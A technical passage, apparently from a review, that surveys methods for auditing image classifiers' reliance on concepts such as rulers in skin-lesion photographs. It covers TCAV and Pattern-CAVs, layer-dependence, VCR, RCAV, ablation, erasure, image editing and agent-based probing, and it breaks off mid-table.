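Auditors usually judge a direction by how accurately its classifier recognises the concept in new images. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed that this accuracy is weak evidence that the direction represents the concept. They trained a classifier for each of 148 objects on the activations of a ResNet-50. For each object, they then collected 50 images that the classifier had wrongly identified as containing it, and trained a second classifier to separate these from ordinary images. The second classifiers recognised the objects with an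 average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first ones, although they had been trained without any examples of the objects. The two directions for each object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, more than the 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet".

Some of the mistaken images may have shown animals that look like horses, so the second classifiers didn't necessarily learn only about backgrounds. But other tests also suggest that they learned about backgrounds. Images generated to match the "car" direction contained roads and vegetation. The "building" direction often responded to the upper corners of a photograph, perhaps because sky there suggests the photograph was taken outdoors.

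Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then replaced the test images' backgrounds with random ones. They compared classifier directions with Pattern-CAVs, which use a difference of averages, and with directions fitted to the objects' outlines. "Pooled" means that a channel has the same weight at every position.

| Type of direction | Accuracy, original backgrounds | Accuracy, random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
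| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Classifier, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% |
| Pattern-CAV | 80.4% | 53.5% |
| Pattern-CAV, pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% |
| Fitted to outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% |
| Fitted to outlines, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so most directions lost nearly all their ability to recognise the object. The edited images may explain part of this drop, since a horse pasted onto a random scene is an unusual input for any network. Directions fitted to outlines lost less, but their accuracy was lower to begin with, and fitting them requires an outline for every example.

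The directions still carried some information about their concepts. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used photographs with dogs to compute TCAV scores of the "dog" direction for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The scores were about 0.7 for dog breeds and close to 0.5 for most other classes. A direction can thus contain enough of the concept for broad comparisons to be correct but still mislead an auditor about a particular shortcut, because it also contains some of the concept's usual surroundings.

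### Pattern-CAVs as a repair

A classifier can learn a misleading direction even when no other feature is correlated with the concept. Suppose a ruler raises the first of two activations by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the true direction is (1, 0). The photograph's brightness, which is unrelated to rulers, shifts both activations by the same random amount. The best way to detect a ruler is to subtract the second activation from the first, which cancels out the brightness. The classifier therefore learns the weights (1, −1), or (0.71, −0.71) when scaled to length 1.

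This direction detects rulers very well, but it is 45 degrees away from the change that a ruler causes. If the gradient of the melanoma score is (1, 2), a ruler raises the score with a slope of 1. The slope along the classifier's direction is 0.71 − 1.41 = −0.71, so the TCAV score would be 0 when it should be 1.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose using the difference between two averages instead:

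$$v_{\text{pattern}}=\text{mean activation with the concept}-\text{mean activation without it}.$$

They call this a Pattern-CAV. In the example, brightness has the same average in both sets, so it cancels out, leaving the correct direction, (1, 0).

The true direction in a real network can be estimated by recording how the activations change between pairs of images that differ only in the concept, such as a skin-lesion photograph with and without an added timestamp. In a test across all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network and three image collections, Pattern-CAVs were closer to this change than classifier directions were. The classifiers were better at detecting the concept, so the best type of direction depends on whether the auditor wants to detect a concept or measure the model's sensitivity to it.

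Pahde and colleagues also used synthetic birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a particular wing. All other parts varied at random, so an accurate model had to use the defining part. On two of the three networks, Pattern-CAVs gave TCAV scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while classifier directions gave scores closer to 0.5. On the third network, all methods reached the maximum distance. A score of 0 is as far from 0.5 as a score of 1, so this measure can't show whether the sign was right.

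Their most practical test used the directions to retrain models, to try to stop them relying on an artefact. In VGG16, a pasted timestamp initially received 62% of the importance in heat maps. Retraining with a Pattern-CAV cut this to 26%, compared with 55% for a common type of classifier direction. In EfficientNet-B0, the Pattern-CAV only reduced it from 55% to 52%.

Averaging doesn't remove features that accompany the concept. Suppose photographs with rulers are also brighter, and brightness adds 0.5 to both activations on average. The Pattern-CAV becomes (1.5, 0.5). A model that ignores rulers but responds to brightness through the second activation might have the gradient (0, 1). Its slope along the Pattern-CAV is then 0.5 for every photograph, so the TCAV score is 1 even though rulers have no effect on the model's output.

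This probably explains why Pattern-CAVs did no better than classifier directions with random backgrounds. Collecting more images of the same kind doesn't help either. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that if a background feature appears in 99 of 100 examples, the one exception barely changes the average. The auditor needs images of rulers in varied settings or, better, pairs of images with and without a ruler.

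### Entangled concepts

Sometimes a model represents two concepts in nearly the same direction. Nicolson and colleagues call such concepts entangled. They studied entanglement with Elements, a collection of synthetic images in which they could control the colour, shape and texture of every object. When all combinations were equally likely, the directions for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the directions were slightly similar. When red objects were always triangles and triangles were always red, the directions were almost the same.

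Nicolson and colleagues then tested the class "striped triangles". In the balanced version, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores in several layers. In the version where only triangles could be red, "red" also scored high. They regard the high score for "red" as misleading because the model probably wasn't using colour, given that it correctly classified all 2,374 images of striped triangles in a test set.

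That argument is not conclusive. In those training images, red was evidence of a triangle, so the model could have learned to raise the class score slightly for red objects while still classifying triangles of other colours correctly. TCAV measures the slope of the score, so it could detect this effect even if accuracy was perfect. To decide between the two explanations, someone would have to recolour the triangles and record the scores.

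The images chosen to represent the absence of a concept also matter. Nicolson and colleagues trained a melanoma classifier on ISIC-2019 and looked for directions inside it for signs that dermatologists use. The classifiers for these signs were only 50–65% accurate when the comparison images were random, and 60–75% accurate when the comparison images were ones that experts had labelled as lacking the sign. With the labelled images, however, the directions for opposites, such as "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures", were often more similar to each other than to any other direction, probably because both mainly pointed away from the same comparison images.

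Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of directions could give meaningful results, even though the TCAV scores looked convincing. Irregular signs had high scores for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores agreed across layers. Convincing scores from unreliable directions also weaken the retinopathy example, because its main evidence was that most scores matched a doctor's expectations.

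### Position in the image

A classifier trained on a convolutional layer has a separate weight for each channel at each position. If rulers usually lie along the bottom edge of the example photographs, the direction will represent "ruler at the bottom". A ruler at the top could affect the output through activations that have no weight in the direction.

Nicolson and colleagues check for this by arranging the direction's weights back into a grid and measuring the length of the weight vector at each position. In the melanoma classifier, the direction for dark image borders had large weights only at the top. Retraining it on randomly flipped photographs made the classifier more accurate but only slightly evened out the weights, so the model itself may represent borders differently depending on where they are.

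Position-dependent directions can also show whether a concept's location matters. For the class "striped triangles on the left", directions for stripes on the left had high TCAV scores, while those for stripes on the right often scored no higher than random directions. An auditor could use the same test to check whether a ruler affects the model's prediction only when it appears in one corner of the image.

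For an ordinary object, pooling is simpler because it gives every position the same weight. Pooling improved accuracy for all three types of direction in the background test, but only by 0.4 to 2 points when the backgrounds were random.

### Different layers, different answers

An auditor also has to choose a layer, and the measured sensitivity can depend on that choice. For example, adding 0.5 to an activation before a ReLU raises the output by 0.5 if the activation is 1, but leaves it at zero if the activation is −1. The same step in one layer therefore has different effects in the next layer for different images, and no single direction there can reproduce all of them.

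Nicolson and colleagues proved that two directions in different layers can be equivalent for every image only if the layers between them compute a linear function, possibly combined with a function that repeats at intervals of the concept vector. Real networks are very unlikely to meet this condition. The researchers also searched a ResNet-50 for the best-matching direction in the next layer and couldn't find an exact match.

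A concept's TCAV score can differ between layers of the same model. In a model trained on Elements, "cross" appeared to raise the score for "solid red squares" in one layer and lower it in the next, although classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer. In the ResNet-50, "striped" appeared to matter for tigers and leopards in one of the last layers but not in earlier ones.

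To find out how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues compared the significant TCAV scores across layers for each concept-class pair. Scores from at least a quarter of the layers conflicted with the majority for 23% of pairs in Elements and 14% in the ResNet-50. The layers were evenly split for 5.5% and 2.1% of pairs, respectively. Most results therefore hold across most layers, but an auditor who tests only one layer can't tell whether a result is an exception.

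Rulers were one of the exceptions. After training the ruler directions on flipped photographs, Nicolson and colleagues found that rulers seemed to raise the melanoma score when measured in one layer and lower it when measured in a later one. The two ruler classifiers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so there was no good reason to trust one layer more than the other, and the researchers were probably right to draw no conclusion about rulers.

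Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found several late layers where the "dog" direction had no clear effect on predictions for dog breeds, even though classifier accuracy generally increases in later layers. Choosing the layer with the most accurate classifier is therefore not a safe rule. Reporting results for every layer shows where they conflict, but resolving those conflicts requires evidence from outside TCAV.

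### Visual Concept Ranking

Visual Concept Ranking (VCR), which Janizek and colleagues published in February 2026, needs only a word for each concept, whereas TCAV needs a new collection of images. VCR applies to models that take an image with a text prompt and answer in text, such as OpenFlamingo.

A CLIP-type model first scores every probe image against every word on a list. The auditor then runs the audited model on the same images with a fixed prompt, such as a question about whether a lesion is malignant, and records one layer's activations at the end of the prompt. For each word, a ridge regression learns to predict the CLIP scores *y* from the activations *A*, where each row of *A* is one image:

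$$\hat{w}=\arg\min_w \|Aw-y\|^2+\lambda\|w\|^2.$$

The last term penalises large weights. Without it, infinitely many sets of weights would fit the data perfectly, because there are thousands of activations and only hundreds of images. The weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept direction *v*.

VCR then averages the slopes over all *N* images:

$$\psi=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla S(a_i)\cdot v.$$

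Here *aᵢ* is the activations for image *i*, and *S* is the logarithm of the probability that the model answers "malignant", divided by the number of text fragments in that answer. The average takes the size of the slopes into account and the TCAV score does not, so the two measures can disagree. If the slope is 0.1 on 90 images and −2 on the other 10, the TCAV score is 0.9, which suggests that the concept raises the output. The average slope is −0.11, which suggests that the concept lowers it, and an auditor would want to look at the 10 images with negative slopes.

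The sizes of the slopes are still hard to compare between concepts, because each slope describes a step of the same length. Adding a ruler to an image might move the activations much further along the ruler direction than adding a hair would move them along the hair direction.

The method is fast because it computes the gradients, the slow part, only once per image. With 328 images and one graphics card, testing 20,000 concepts took 60 to 90 seconds, only eight seconds more than testing 500.

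VCR repeats the analysis on resampled sets of images and uses a t-test to compare the average slopes with zero. It divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of concepts, which gives 0.0000025 for 20,000 words. As with TCAV's test, weak evidence can pass even this low threshold, because the t-statistic grows with the number of resamples. Suppose the average slope is 0.5 and varies between resamples with a standard deviation of 1. That spread already shows how uncertain the slope is, and a value half a standard deviation from zero is very weak evidence. But with 400 resamples, the t-statistic is 0.5 / (1/√400) = 10, which easily passes. The range of the resampled slopes is a better guide to whether the slope differs from zero.

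Janizek and colleagues tested VCR on eight pairs of simple visual features, such as red and green or square and circle. They trained copies of OpenFlamingo-4B, each on 400 synthetic images, and varied how strongly each feature predicted the label. To measure a feature's real effect, they compared the model's answers on images with and without it, in a test set where all combinations were equally common. Two features per pair, five strengths and ten repetitions gave 800 comparisons between a VCR score and a measured effect.

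The overall correlation between the VCR scores and the real effects was 0.53, so a linear fit would account for about 28% of the variation in those effects. For six of the eight pairs, the correlation was above 0.6. These correlations are strong enough for choosing what to test next, but too weak for estimating how much a particular concept matters.

Even this may be slightly optimistic. For two pairs, "empty" versus "filled" and "striped" versus "solid", the expected words were not significant, so Janizek and colleagues looked at the top results and switched to "loops", "spots", "bars" and "cube". An auditor who doesn't know the right answer couldn't choose the words this way.

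A simpler measure, the correlation between CLIP scores and the model's predictions, did slightly better than VCR in this test, and it uses no gradients or activations. VCR has the advantage when the probe images have different correlations from the training images.

For the other two of the eight pairs, the ones about position, VCR's scores had no significant positive correlation with the real effects. The CLIP labels are a likely cause, since the models that Kamath and colleagues tested were barely better than chance at spatial relations. Nicolson and colleagues found useful directions for "left" and "right" in other networks when they used example images instead of words, so an auditor who suspects that a ruler's position matters should probably build the direction from images.

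Errors in VCR's directions also affect its results. Pahde and colleagues found ridge regression less accurate than Pattern-CAVs, and CLIP adds another source of error because it tends to infer objects from their context. VCR also needs gradients, so it can't test commercial models that only return answers.

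## Concept sensitivity measured by intervention

A derivative describes only an infinitely small change, so it can miss the effect of adding a real ruler. Suppose a classifier's melanoma score stays flat until the ruler concept reaches a strength of 2 in some layer, then rises by 1.5 for each further unit. In a photograph without a ruler, the strength is 0, so the derivative there is zero. If adding a ruler brings the strength to 4, the score rises by 3. Measuring this change requires an *intervention*, which means deliberately changing the concept in the image or in the model's activations and recording how the output changes.

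### The causal concept effect

In 2019, Goyal and colleagues proposed a measure called the *causal concept effect*. Let *F*(*I*) be the model's output for image *I*, and let *X* be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. In the notation of *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, the effect is

$$\text{CaCE}=E[F(I)\mid do(X=1)]-E[F(I)\mid do(X=0)].$$

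The *do* means that someone sets the concept to that value, rather than selecting images that already have it. Suppose photographs that happen to contain a ruler have an average melanoma score of 2.5, and the others average 0.5. That gap of 2 is weak evidence of the ruler's effect, because clinicians may mostly measure large lesions. Suppose an auditor then adds a ruler to four photographs, and their scores go from 1.0 to 1.8, from 0.2 to 0.9, from −0.5 to 0.1 and from 2.0 to 2.3. The average rise of 0.6 is the ruler's effect on these photographs. Winkler and colleagues' scale-bar study was an experiment of this kind.

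An average can hide effects that cancel out. If a ruler raises the score by 2 on half of the photographs and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the causal concept effect is zero, although the output depends on the ruler in every photograph. The individual differences, or the average of their absolute values, would show this dependence.

### A finite step along a concept direction

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, replaced TCAV's derivative with a step of finite length. Their method, RCAV, adds a multiple of the concept direction *v* to a layer's activations *f*(*x*), runs the rest of the network and records the change in the probability *p* of a class:

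$$s(x)=p\big(f(x)+\alpha v\big)-p\big(f(x)\big).$$

The step length *α* was 10 in their main experiments. To test the method, they trained a network on images of lymph-node tissue in which they had raised the contrast of the cancerous tissue, so that contrast became a shortcut. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3%, which people can hardly see, and used the resulting change in output as the true effect for that image. RCAV put 92% of image pairs in the right order of sensitivity, compared with 45% for TCAV and 50% expected from guessing.

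Pfau and colleagues suggest that the derivative fails even for changes this small, but their other results make that explanation doubtful. The 45% comes from the earliest of four layers. In the other three, TCAV reached 68% to 70% and RCAV reached 83% to 91%. In the earliest layer, RCAV's average effect grew in proportion to the step length between 0.1 and 10, and a step of only 0.1 ordered 81% of pairs correctly. A derivative should do about as well as a step that small. Their version of TCAV used the cosine similarity between the gradient and the concept direction, which discards the gradient's length. This may explain more of the difference between the two methods than RCAV's finite step does.

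RCAV's significance test is probably the more useful contribution. The auditor shuffles the labels of the example images, trains a new direction on the shuffled labels, and repeats this up to 500 times. A concept passes only if its score is more extreme than nearly all the scores from shuffled labels. Pfau and colleagues tried this on two concepts that seemed unrelated to their classes, colour for "apron" and texture for "great white shark". Both were significant in every layer under TCAV's t-test, but neither was significant under RCAV after a correction for the number of tests. Most of the improvement came from the shuffling. Before that correction, RCAV's false positive rate for the shark was 93% with a t-test and 13% with shuffled labels. It isn't certain that the network ignores colour in aprons, so some of these "false" positives could be real.

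A longer step doesn't help if the direction is wrong. In a second test, on clothes with artificial textures, RCAV ordered only 64% of pairs correctly. Pfau and colleagues compared the activations before and after each change of texture and found that no single direction described the changes well. By their measure, the best direction captured 24% to 44% of them, depending on the layer, compared with up to 84% for changes in image contrast.

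### Switching off a unit

An auditor can also remove a unit's contribution, which researchers call *ablation*. The simplest version sets the unit's activation to zero, but that value may be unusual for it. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on photographs with a ruler and 4 on the rest, and each increase of 1 in its activation adds 0.5 to the melanoma score. Setting the neuron to zero lowers the score of a ruler photograph by 2.5. Setting it to 4, its usual value without a ruler, lowers the score by 0.5, which is the ruler's entire contribution through this neuron.

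Ablation can also make a unit look less important than it is. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes earlier work on language models in which normally inactive backup components took over when researchers switched off another component. In an image classifier, other neurons may carry the same information, as they probably did in Dreyer and colleagues' pruning experiment.

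### Erasing a concept from a layer

Erasure removes a concept from a layer's activations as a whole, whichever neurons carry it. The simplest way is to subtract the part of the activations that lies along the concept's vector, but this also weakens any concept whose vector points partly the same way. Suppose a layer's two activations for a photograph are (3, 1). The vector for "ruler" is (1, 0) and the vector for "tape measure" is (0.6, 0.8), so the strengths of the two concepts are 3 and 2.6. Subtracting the ruler part leaves (0, 1), and the strength of "tape measure" drops to 0.8.

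Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, introduced a method that holds the other concepts fixed. Let *z* be the original activations, *C* a matrix with the concept vectors as its columns, and *t* the list of target strengths, with zero for each erased concept and the original strength for the rest. The new activations are

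$$r=z-C\,(C^{\top}C)^{+}(C^{\top}z-t),$$

where the plus sign stands for the pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse. In the example, *r* is (0, 3.25). The strength of "ruler" is now zero and that of "tape measure" is still 2.6, but the second activation has more than tripled, perhaps to a value that no photograph would produce.

They compared this with two older methods. SpLiCE writes the activations as a sum of a few concept vectors, then rebuilds the activations without the erased concept's vector. LEACE uses labelled examples to find the smallest change to the activations that prevents any linear classifier from detecting the concept, although a later nonlinear layer might still detect it.

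A good check on any of these methods is to run it without erasing any concept and see whether the prediction stays the same. SpLiCE often failed this check on VGG19 networks because rebuilding the activations alone changed the prediction. Canizales and colleagues stopped using SpLiCE for those networks, and for the other networks they kept only the images on which every method passed.

### Minimal sets of concepts

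Erasing one concept at a time can miss a model's reliance on a concept. Suppose a classifier predicts "ship" if it detects either a harbour or a hull. In a photograph with both, erasing only one leaves the prediction unchanged, so neither seems to matter. Canizales and colleagues therefore search for sets of concepts. A *contrastive* explanation is a set whose erasure changes the prediction, here {harbour, hull}. An *abductive* explanation is a set that preserves the prediction when the auditor erases everything else, here {harbour} or {hull}. Both kinds must be minimal, meaning that no smaller set within them has the same effect.

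With 150 concepts there are about 10⁴⁵ possible sets. To make the search feasible, the method assumes that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original answer. Canizales and colleagues report evidence for this in their models, but the assumption can fail when a concept counts against the answer. Suppose a classifier predicts "benign" if a total is above zero, and that a smooth border adds 1, symmetry adds 1 and a ruler subtracts 1.5. The total is 0.5, so the prediction is "benign". With symmetry and the ruler erased, the total is 1 and the prediction is still "benign", but restoring the ruler lowers the total to −0.5 and changes the prediction. An auditor looking for shortcuts would especially want to know about a concept like the ruler.

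Canizales and colleagues tested five classifiers on everyday images and satellite photographs. They looked at groups of images with the same outcome, such as cars that a model classified correctly. In each of the four groups they describe in detail, five or fewer sets of concepts covered every image under at least one erasure method. Sets of one or two concepts usually covered more images than larger sets. An auditor could therefore read the main results quickly.

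It is less clear that the results reflect how the model works. For correctly classified cars, one search algorithm found an average of about 1,600 contrastive sets per image with the new erasure method, 167 with LEACE and 56 with SpLiCE. Some of the sets that covered the most images were also absurd. For satellite images of annual crops, keeping only "fairy" or only "coal" could preserve CLIP's answer, and one set for ships was "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". The vector for "sausage" may overlap with vectors that matter. Running the search on random words would show how often a meaningless set passes.

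### Edits that work through a dormant pathway

Steps, ablation and erasure can all produce activations that no image would produce. The later layers learned to handle only the activations that occur in training, so their response to anything else may be unrelated to how the model normally works.

Makelov and colleagues showed how this can create a convincing false result. They studied *patching*, in which a researcher takes the activations' value along a direction *v* from one input, *A*, and inserts it into another, *B*:

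$$a_B^{\text{patched}}=a_B+(v\cdot a_A-v\cdot a_B)\,v.$$

Suppose a layer's first activation is 1 for photographs with a ruler and −1 for photographs without one, but later layers don't use it. The second activation is 0 for every photograph, but each unit added to it would raise the melanoma score by 3. This model doesn't rely on rulers. An auditor patches along *v* = (0.71, 0.71), from a ruler photograph at (1, 0) into one without a ruler at (−1, 0). The values along *v* are 0.71 and −0.71, so the patch adds 1.41 times *v*, which is (1, 1). The result is (0, 1), and the melanoma score rises by 3.

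The first half of *v* correlates with rulers and the second half affects the output, but neither does both. The effect comes through a pathway that is inactive on real photographs. An auditor could discover this by plotting the second activation for the whole probe set and seeing that it never comes near 1.

Makelov and colleagues found such directions in language models and argue that they are common in one type of layer. One of the directions seemed to encode the position of a name in a sentence, but it was in a layer that contributed very little to the task. They had found it with an automated search for directions that change the output when patched, and such a search can easily pick up the combination in the example. The risk is probably lower for a concept direction trained on labelled images, because it isn't selected for its effect on the output, but some risk remains because these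 directions often contain components unrelated to the concept. Patching can also work properly. In a different part of the model, they found a direction for the name's position and confirmed with further experiments that the model used it.

### Changing the image

Editing the image avoids dormant pathways of this kind because the activations come from an actual input. It requires only the model's outputs, so it also works on commercial models, and anyone can look at the edited image to see what changed. An auditor can also test a concept that the model never learned to represent, for which there may be no direction to edit. The main difficulty is changing the concept and nothing else.

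Pasting is the simplest edit. *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2025) studies the coloured patches that appear beside many harmless moles in a public collection of skin photographs. Penzel and Denzler trained four networks on data in which half of the harmless moles had a patch, and four on data without patches. They then gradually blended patches into ten melanoma photographs that the networks had classified correctly, using five patches for each photograph.

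They measured the average absolute change in the output per step of the edit:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{x}\left|\nabla_x F(I_x)\right|,$$

where *m* is the number of versions of the image and *I*ₓ is the version at step *x*. A score of 0.01 means that the output changes by one percentage point per step on average. The three convolutional networks trained with patches scored about 0.005 and the vision transformer scored 0.002, while the networks trained without patches scored at most 0.0006. In one of the convolutional networks, the patches changed the average prediction from melanoma to harmless. Since the networks differed in whether their training data had patches, this is good evidence that the edit measured what it was supposed to. A pasted patch also covers skin and adds an edge, so pasting a piece of plain skin in the same place would be a useful control.

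Real photographs can serve as interventions too. Penzel and Denzler filmed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable and used CLIP to compare each frame with text descriptions. Similarity to the correct animal's description was highest when the toy stood sideways and lowest when it faced towards or away from the camera. Each toy stayed the same throughout, so the test did not rely on an image generator.

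### Gradual edits with an image-editing model

For concepts that are hard to paste, such as fur colour, Penzel and Denzler used a model that edits images from written instructions. At each stage, the model predicts once with the instruction and once without, then multiplies the difference by a number called the guidance scale. Raising this number makes the image follow the instruction more closely, so the auditor gets a series of images from the original to a strong edit.

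A series of edited images can reveal effects that a single comparison would miss. Suppose a model estimates age from photographs, and someone gradually changes a young person's hair from brown to grey to white. The estimate might rise as the hair turns grey, then fall back as it turns white, because some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only the first and last images would show no effect.

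One test of the method used three small networks trained to tell cats from dogs. The first was trained on ordinary photographs, the second on only dark cats and light dogs, and the third on only light cats and dark dogs. The second was 94% accurate on new photographs with the same pattern and 46% accurate on the opposite pattern, so it relied on fur colour. Darkening the fur of a light dog changed the output of both biased networks but not of the unbiased one.

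The scores for that dog differed much less than the answers did: 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the unbiased one. This is probably because the score adds up movement in both directions. An output that rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and falls back to 0.1 over 60 steps scores 0.01, as does one that rises from 0.1 to 0.7, but only the second changes the answer. The difference was clearer over many images of light cats made darker, where the unbiased network scored 0.0010 and the biased ones 0.0025 and 0.0041. An auditor should look at the curve as well as the score.

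When asked to darken the background and leave the fur alone, the editing model sometimes changed the animal's colour or replaced the animal instead. Penzel and Denzler noticed this when they looked at the images, and switched to a simple filter that darkens or brightens pixels near the edges. The filter also altered some of the animals, which may be why the unbiased network mistook a few of the edited dogs for cats. Fur edits were more reliable, but the colour began to change at a different guidance scale in each image, so the same step can darken the fur by different amounts in different images. Scores were generally higher on ten images whose edits they had checked by hand than on the full set.

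A more fundamental reason to check by eye is that an editing model learns which properties occur together, but not which ones should stay fixed when another changes. If grey hair and wrinkles usually go together in its training data, an instruction to make the hair grey may also add wrinkles, and the auditor would measure the effect of both.

Their significance test doesn't help with this problem. It shuffles the order of the outputs 10,000 times and checks whether the real order gives an unusual score. Every background edit passed, including one with a score of only 0.00004, because any output that changes smoothly with the edit looks different from a shuffled one.

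The result may also apply to only one version of a model. Penzel and Denzler trained networks to tell young faces from old ones. After each pass through the training data, they measured how grey hair in one young person's photograph affected the network's output. In one network the effect rose and fell sharply even late in training, although the network classified the original photograph correctly every time.

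### An agent that proposes its own tests

All of these tests need someone to name the concept first. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, gave this job to a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their agent, SAIA, can run the audited model on any image, look up the real images with the highest scores, generate new images and edit existing ones. It works in rounds:

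1. The agent proposes attributes that might affect the score, writes code to test them and settles on a description, such as "prefers teddy bears in educational settings".
2. Another language model writes ten prompts for images that fit the description and ten for images that show the object without the attribute. An image generator produces the images.
3. If the audited model's average scores for the two groups are far enough apart, the agent stops. Otherwise it studies the exceptions and starts again. In the teddy bear example, it noticed that the high scores went with children playing with the bear, whether or not the setting was educational.

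Most runs took two to four rounds, and ten rounds cost about $3.

Li and colleagues built 130 test models that rely on attributes in known ways, covering 18 kinds of reliance. Each combines an object detector with a second model that checks for an attribute. For example, a bird detector that relies on beaches gives its full score to a bird on a beach and a reduced score to a bird elsewhere. The agent's descriptions predicted the models' scores better than descriptions based only on the top images, descriptions from an agent that never checked its conclusion, or the best description from ten runs of that agent. This suggests that checking the conclusion helps more than repeated runs without a check.

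Another ten models each relied on two attributes. When both had to be present, as in a detector for wooden benches on beaches, SAIA identified both in four of five models. When either was enough, it identified both in only one of five, probably because it stopped after finding one explanation that worked. The agent that never checked its conclusions didn't identify both attributes in any of the ten models. For a detector that gave higher scores to benches that were wooden or on a beach, SAIA answered that it preferred traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings. Park benches are often made of wood, so this description partly matches the detector's scores but misidentifies their cause.

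The image generator can also cause mistakes. When Li and colleagues replaced half of the agent's prompts with blank ones, the agent detected the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials. A consistent bias is harder to detect. When prompted for a person wearing a tie, the generator nearly always produced a man, so a tie detector that relied on men would seem to work on everyone. SAIA still found this reliance, but it needed more rounds when the generator's bias matched the detector's.

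The agent also examined two existing models, CLIP and YOLOv8, a detector of objects in street scenes. Li and colleagues checked five of its findings on real photographs with and without the attribute:

| Model and object | Attribute | Generated images, with / without | Real images, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
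| CLIP, wine glass | Found by the agent | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | Angled or rear view | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The direction was the same in every case, but the sizes varied widely. The real photographs are also not matched pairs. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk may be smaller or partly hidden, which would lower the detector's score even if the crosswalk itself had no effect. The two groups of generated images have the same weakness. To confirm the crosswalk finding, an auditor would have to remove the crosswalk markings from a single street scene.

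### DEXTER: generating the activating images

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses no probe set. A language model, BERT, fills in the blanks in a sentence such as "a picture of a" followed by several blanks. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, produces an image from the completed sentence, and the audited classifier scores it. Because every stage is differentiable, the method can use the score's gradient to adjust a set of numbers that steer BERT's choice of words. The search was unstable without a second training signal, which rewards words that have worked well so far. Another model then captions 50 of the successful images and writes a report on what they have in common. The search takes about ten minutes per class and requires access to the classifier's gradients.

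Carnemolla and colleagues tested the prompts on 30 ImageNet classes. For 15 of these, the features of interest were spurious, such as snow for "dog sled", and for the other 15 they were part of the object. They generated 100 images per class and measured how strongly the images activated it:

| Prompt | Spurious features | Features of the object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1 | 86.4 | 64.7 |
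| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 | 75.4 |

Nearly all of the improvement over the class name came from the classes with spurious features, as expected if the search finds context the classifier relies on. But the scores varied widely between classes, so the averages are imprecise.

A more practical test used the words to find groups of photographs on which a classifier did badly. In a collection of celebrity portraits, few of the blond people are men, and an ordinary classifier for blond hair was 47.7% accurate on its worst group. Retraining it with groups based on DEXTER's words raised this to 91.3%, about the same as the best methods that take their words from the training images. The retraining itself still needed photographs.

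DEXTER's reports resemble a concept frequency count on synthetic images. They describe what appears in high-scoring images, and a concept can appear there because the generator tends to draw it. To check for this, Carnemolla and colleagues added the main cues from each report to a plain prompt for the class. The average activation score rose from 64.7 to 81.1. Adding young people and sharks raised the score for "snorkel" from 41 to 94, but adding dark clothing, sunglasses and aiming lowered the score for "rifle" from 85 to 68.

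This confirms that the cues usually help produce images the classifier recognises, but each new prompt produces a new image, often with several cues. The plain prompt for "balance beam" scored zero, so the generator may not have drawn a balance beam until the longer prompt mentioned athletes and a gym. Adding only a shark to an existing picture of a snorkel would show whether the classifier relies on sharks to recognise snorkels.

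## When frequency and sensitivity disagree

A hospital's marker can appear on most of the chest X-rays that a model scores highest for pneumonia, even if erasing it from all of them would leave the scores unchanged. An auditor who concludes from a high concept frequency that the model relies on the concept is depending on four premises:

- The concept is over-represented in the unit's highly activating images.
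- The unit responds to the concept itself, and not to something that tends to accompany it.
- The output depends on the unit.
- No other part of the model cancels the unit's effect.

Labelling errors and chance can make a concept look over-represented when it isn't, but an auditor can check for both. It is easier to overlook units whose effects cancel out. Suppose a marker activates one unit that adds 0.5 to the pneumonia score and another that subtracts 0.5. Markers are common in the top images of both units, and switching off either unit changes the score, but adding a marker to an X-ray doesn't change the score.

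If the unit is the pneumonia score, it is also the model's output, so the last two premises hold automatically. The inference then depends on whether the score responds to the marker or to something else that appears with it.

### A marker that accompanies the disease

Janizek and colleagues use an example of this kind to explain why VCR relies on gradients rather than correlations. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 chest X-rays, 200 show lung opacity, a cloudy area that can indicate pneumonia. The hospital's marker is on 80% of those 200 and on 10% of the other 800, so 240 X-rays have a marker, a base rate of 24%. The model's score depends only on opacity.

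The 100 highest-scoring X-rays all show opacity, so about 80 of them have the marker. That is 56 percentage points above the base rate, and almost 14 standard deviations more than expected by chance. A larger probe set or better labels would only make the auditor more confident, yet adding or erasing a marker would not change any score.

A model that used only the marker would produce similar counts:

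| Model | Opacity in the top 100 | Marker in the top 100 |
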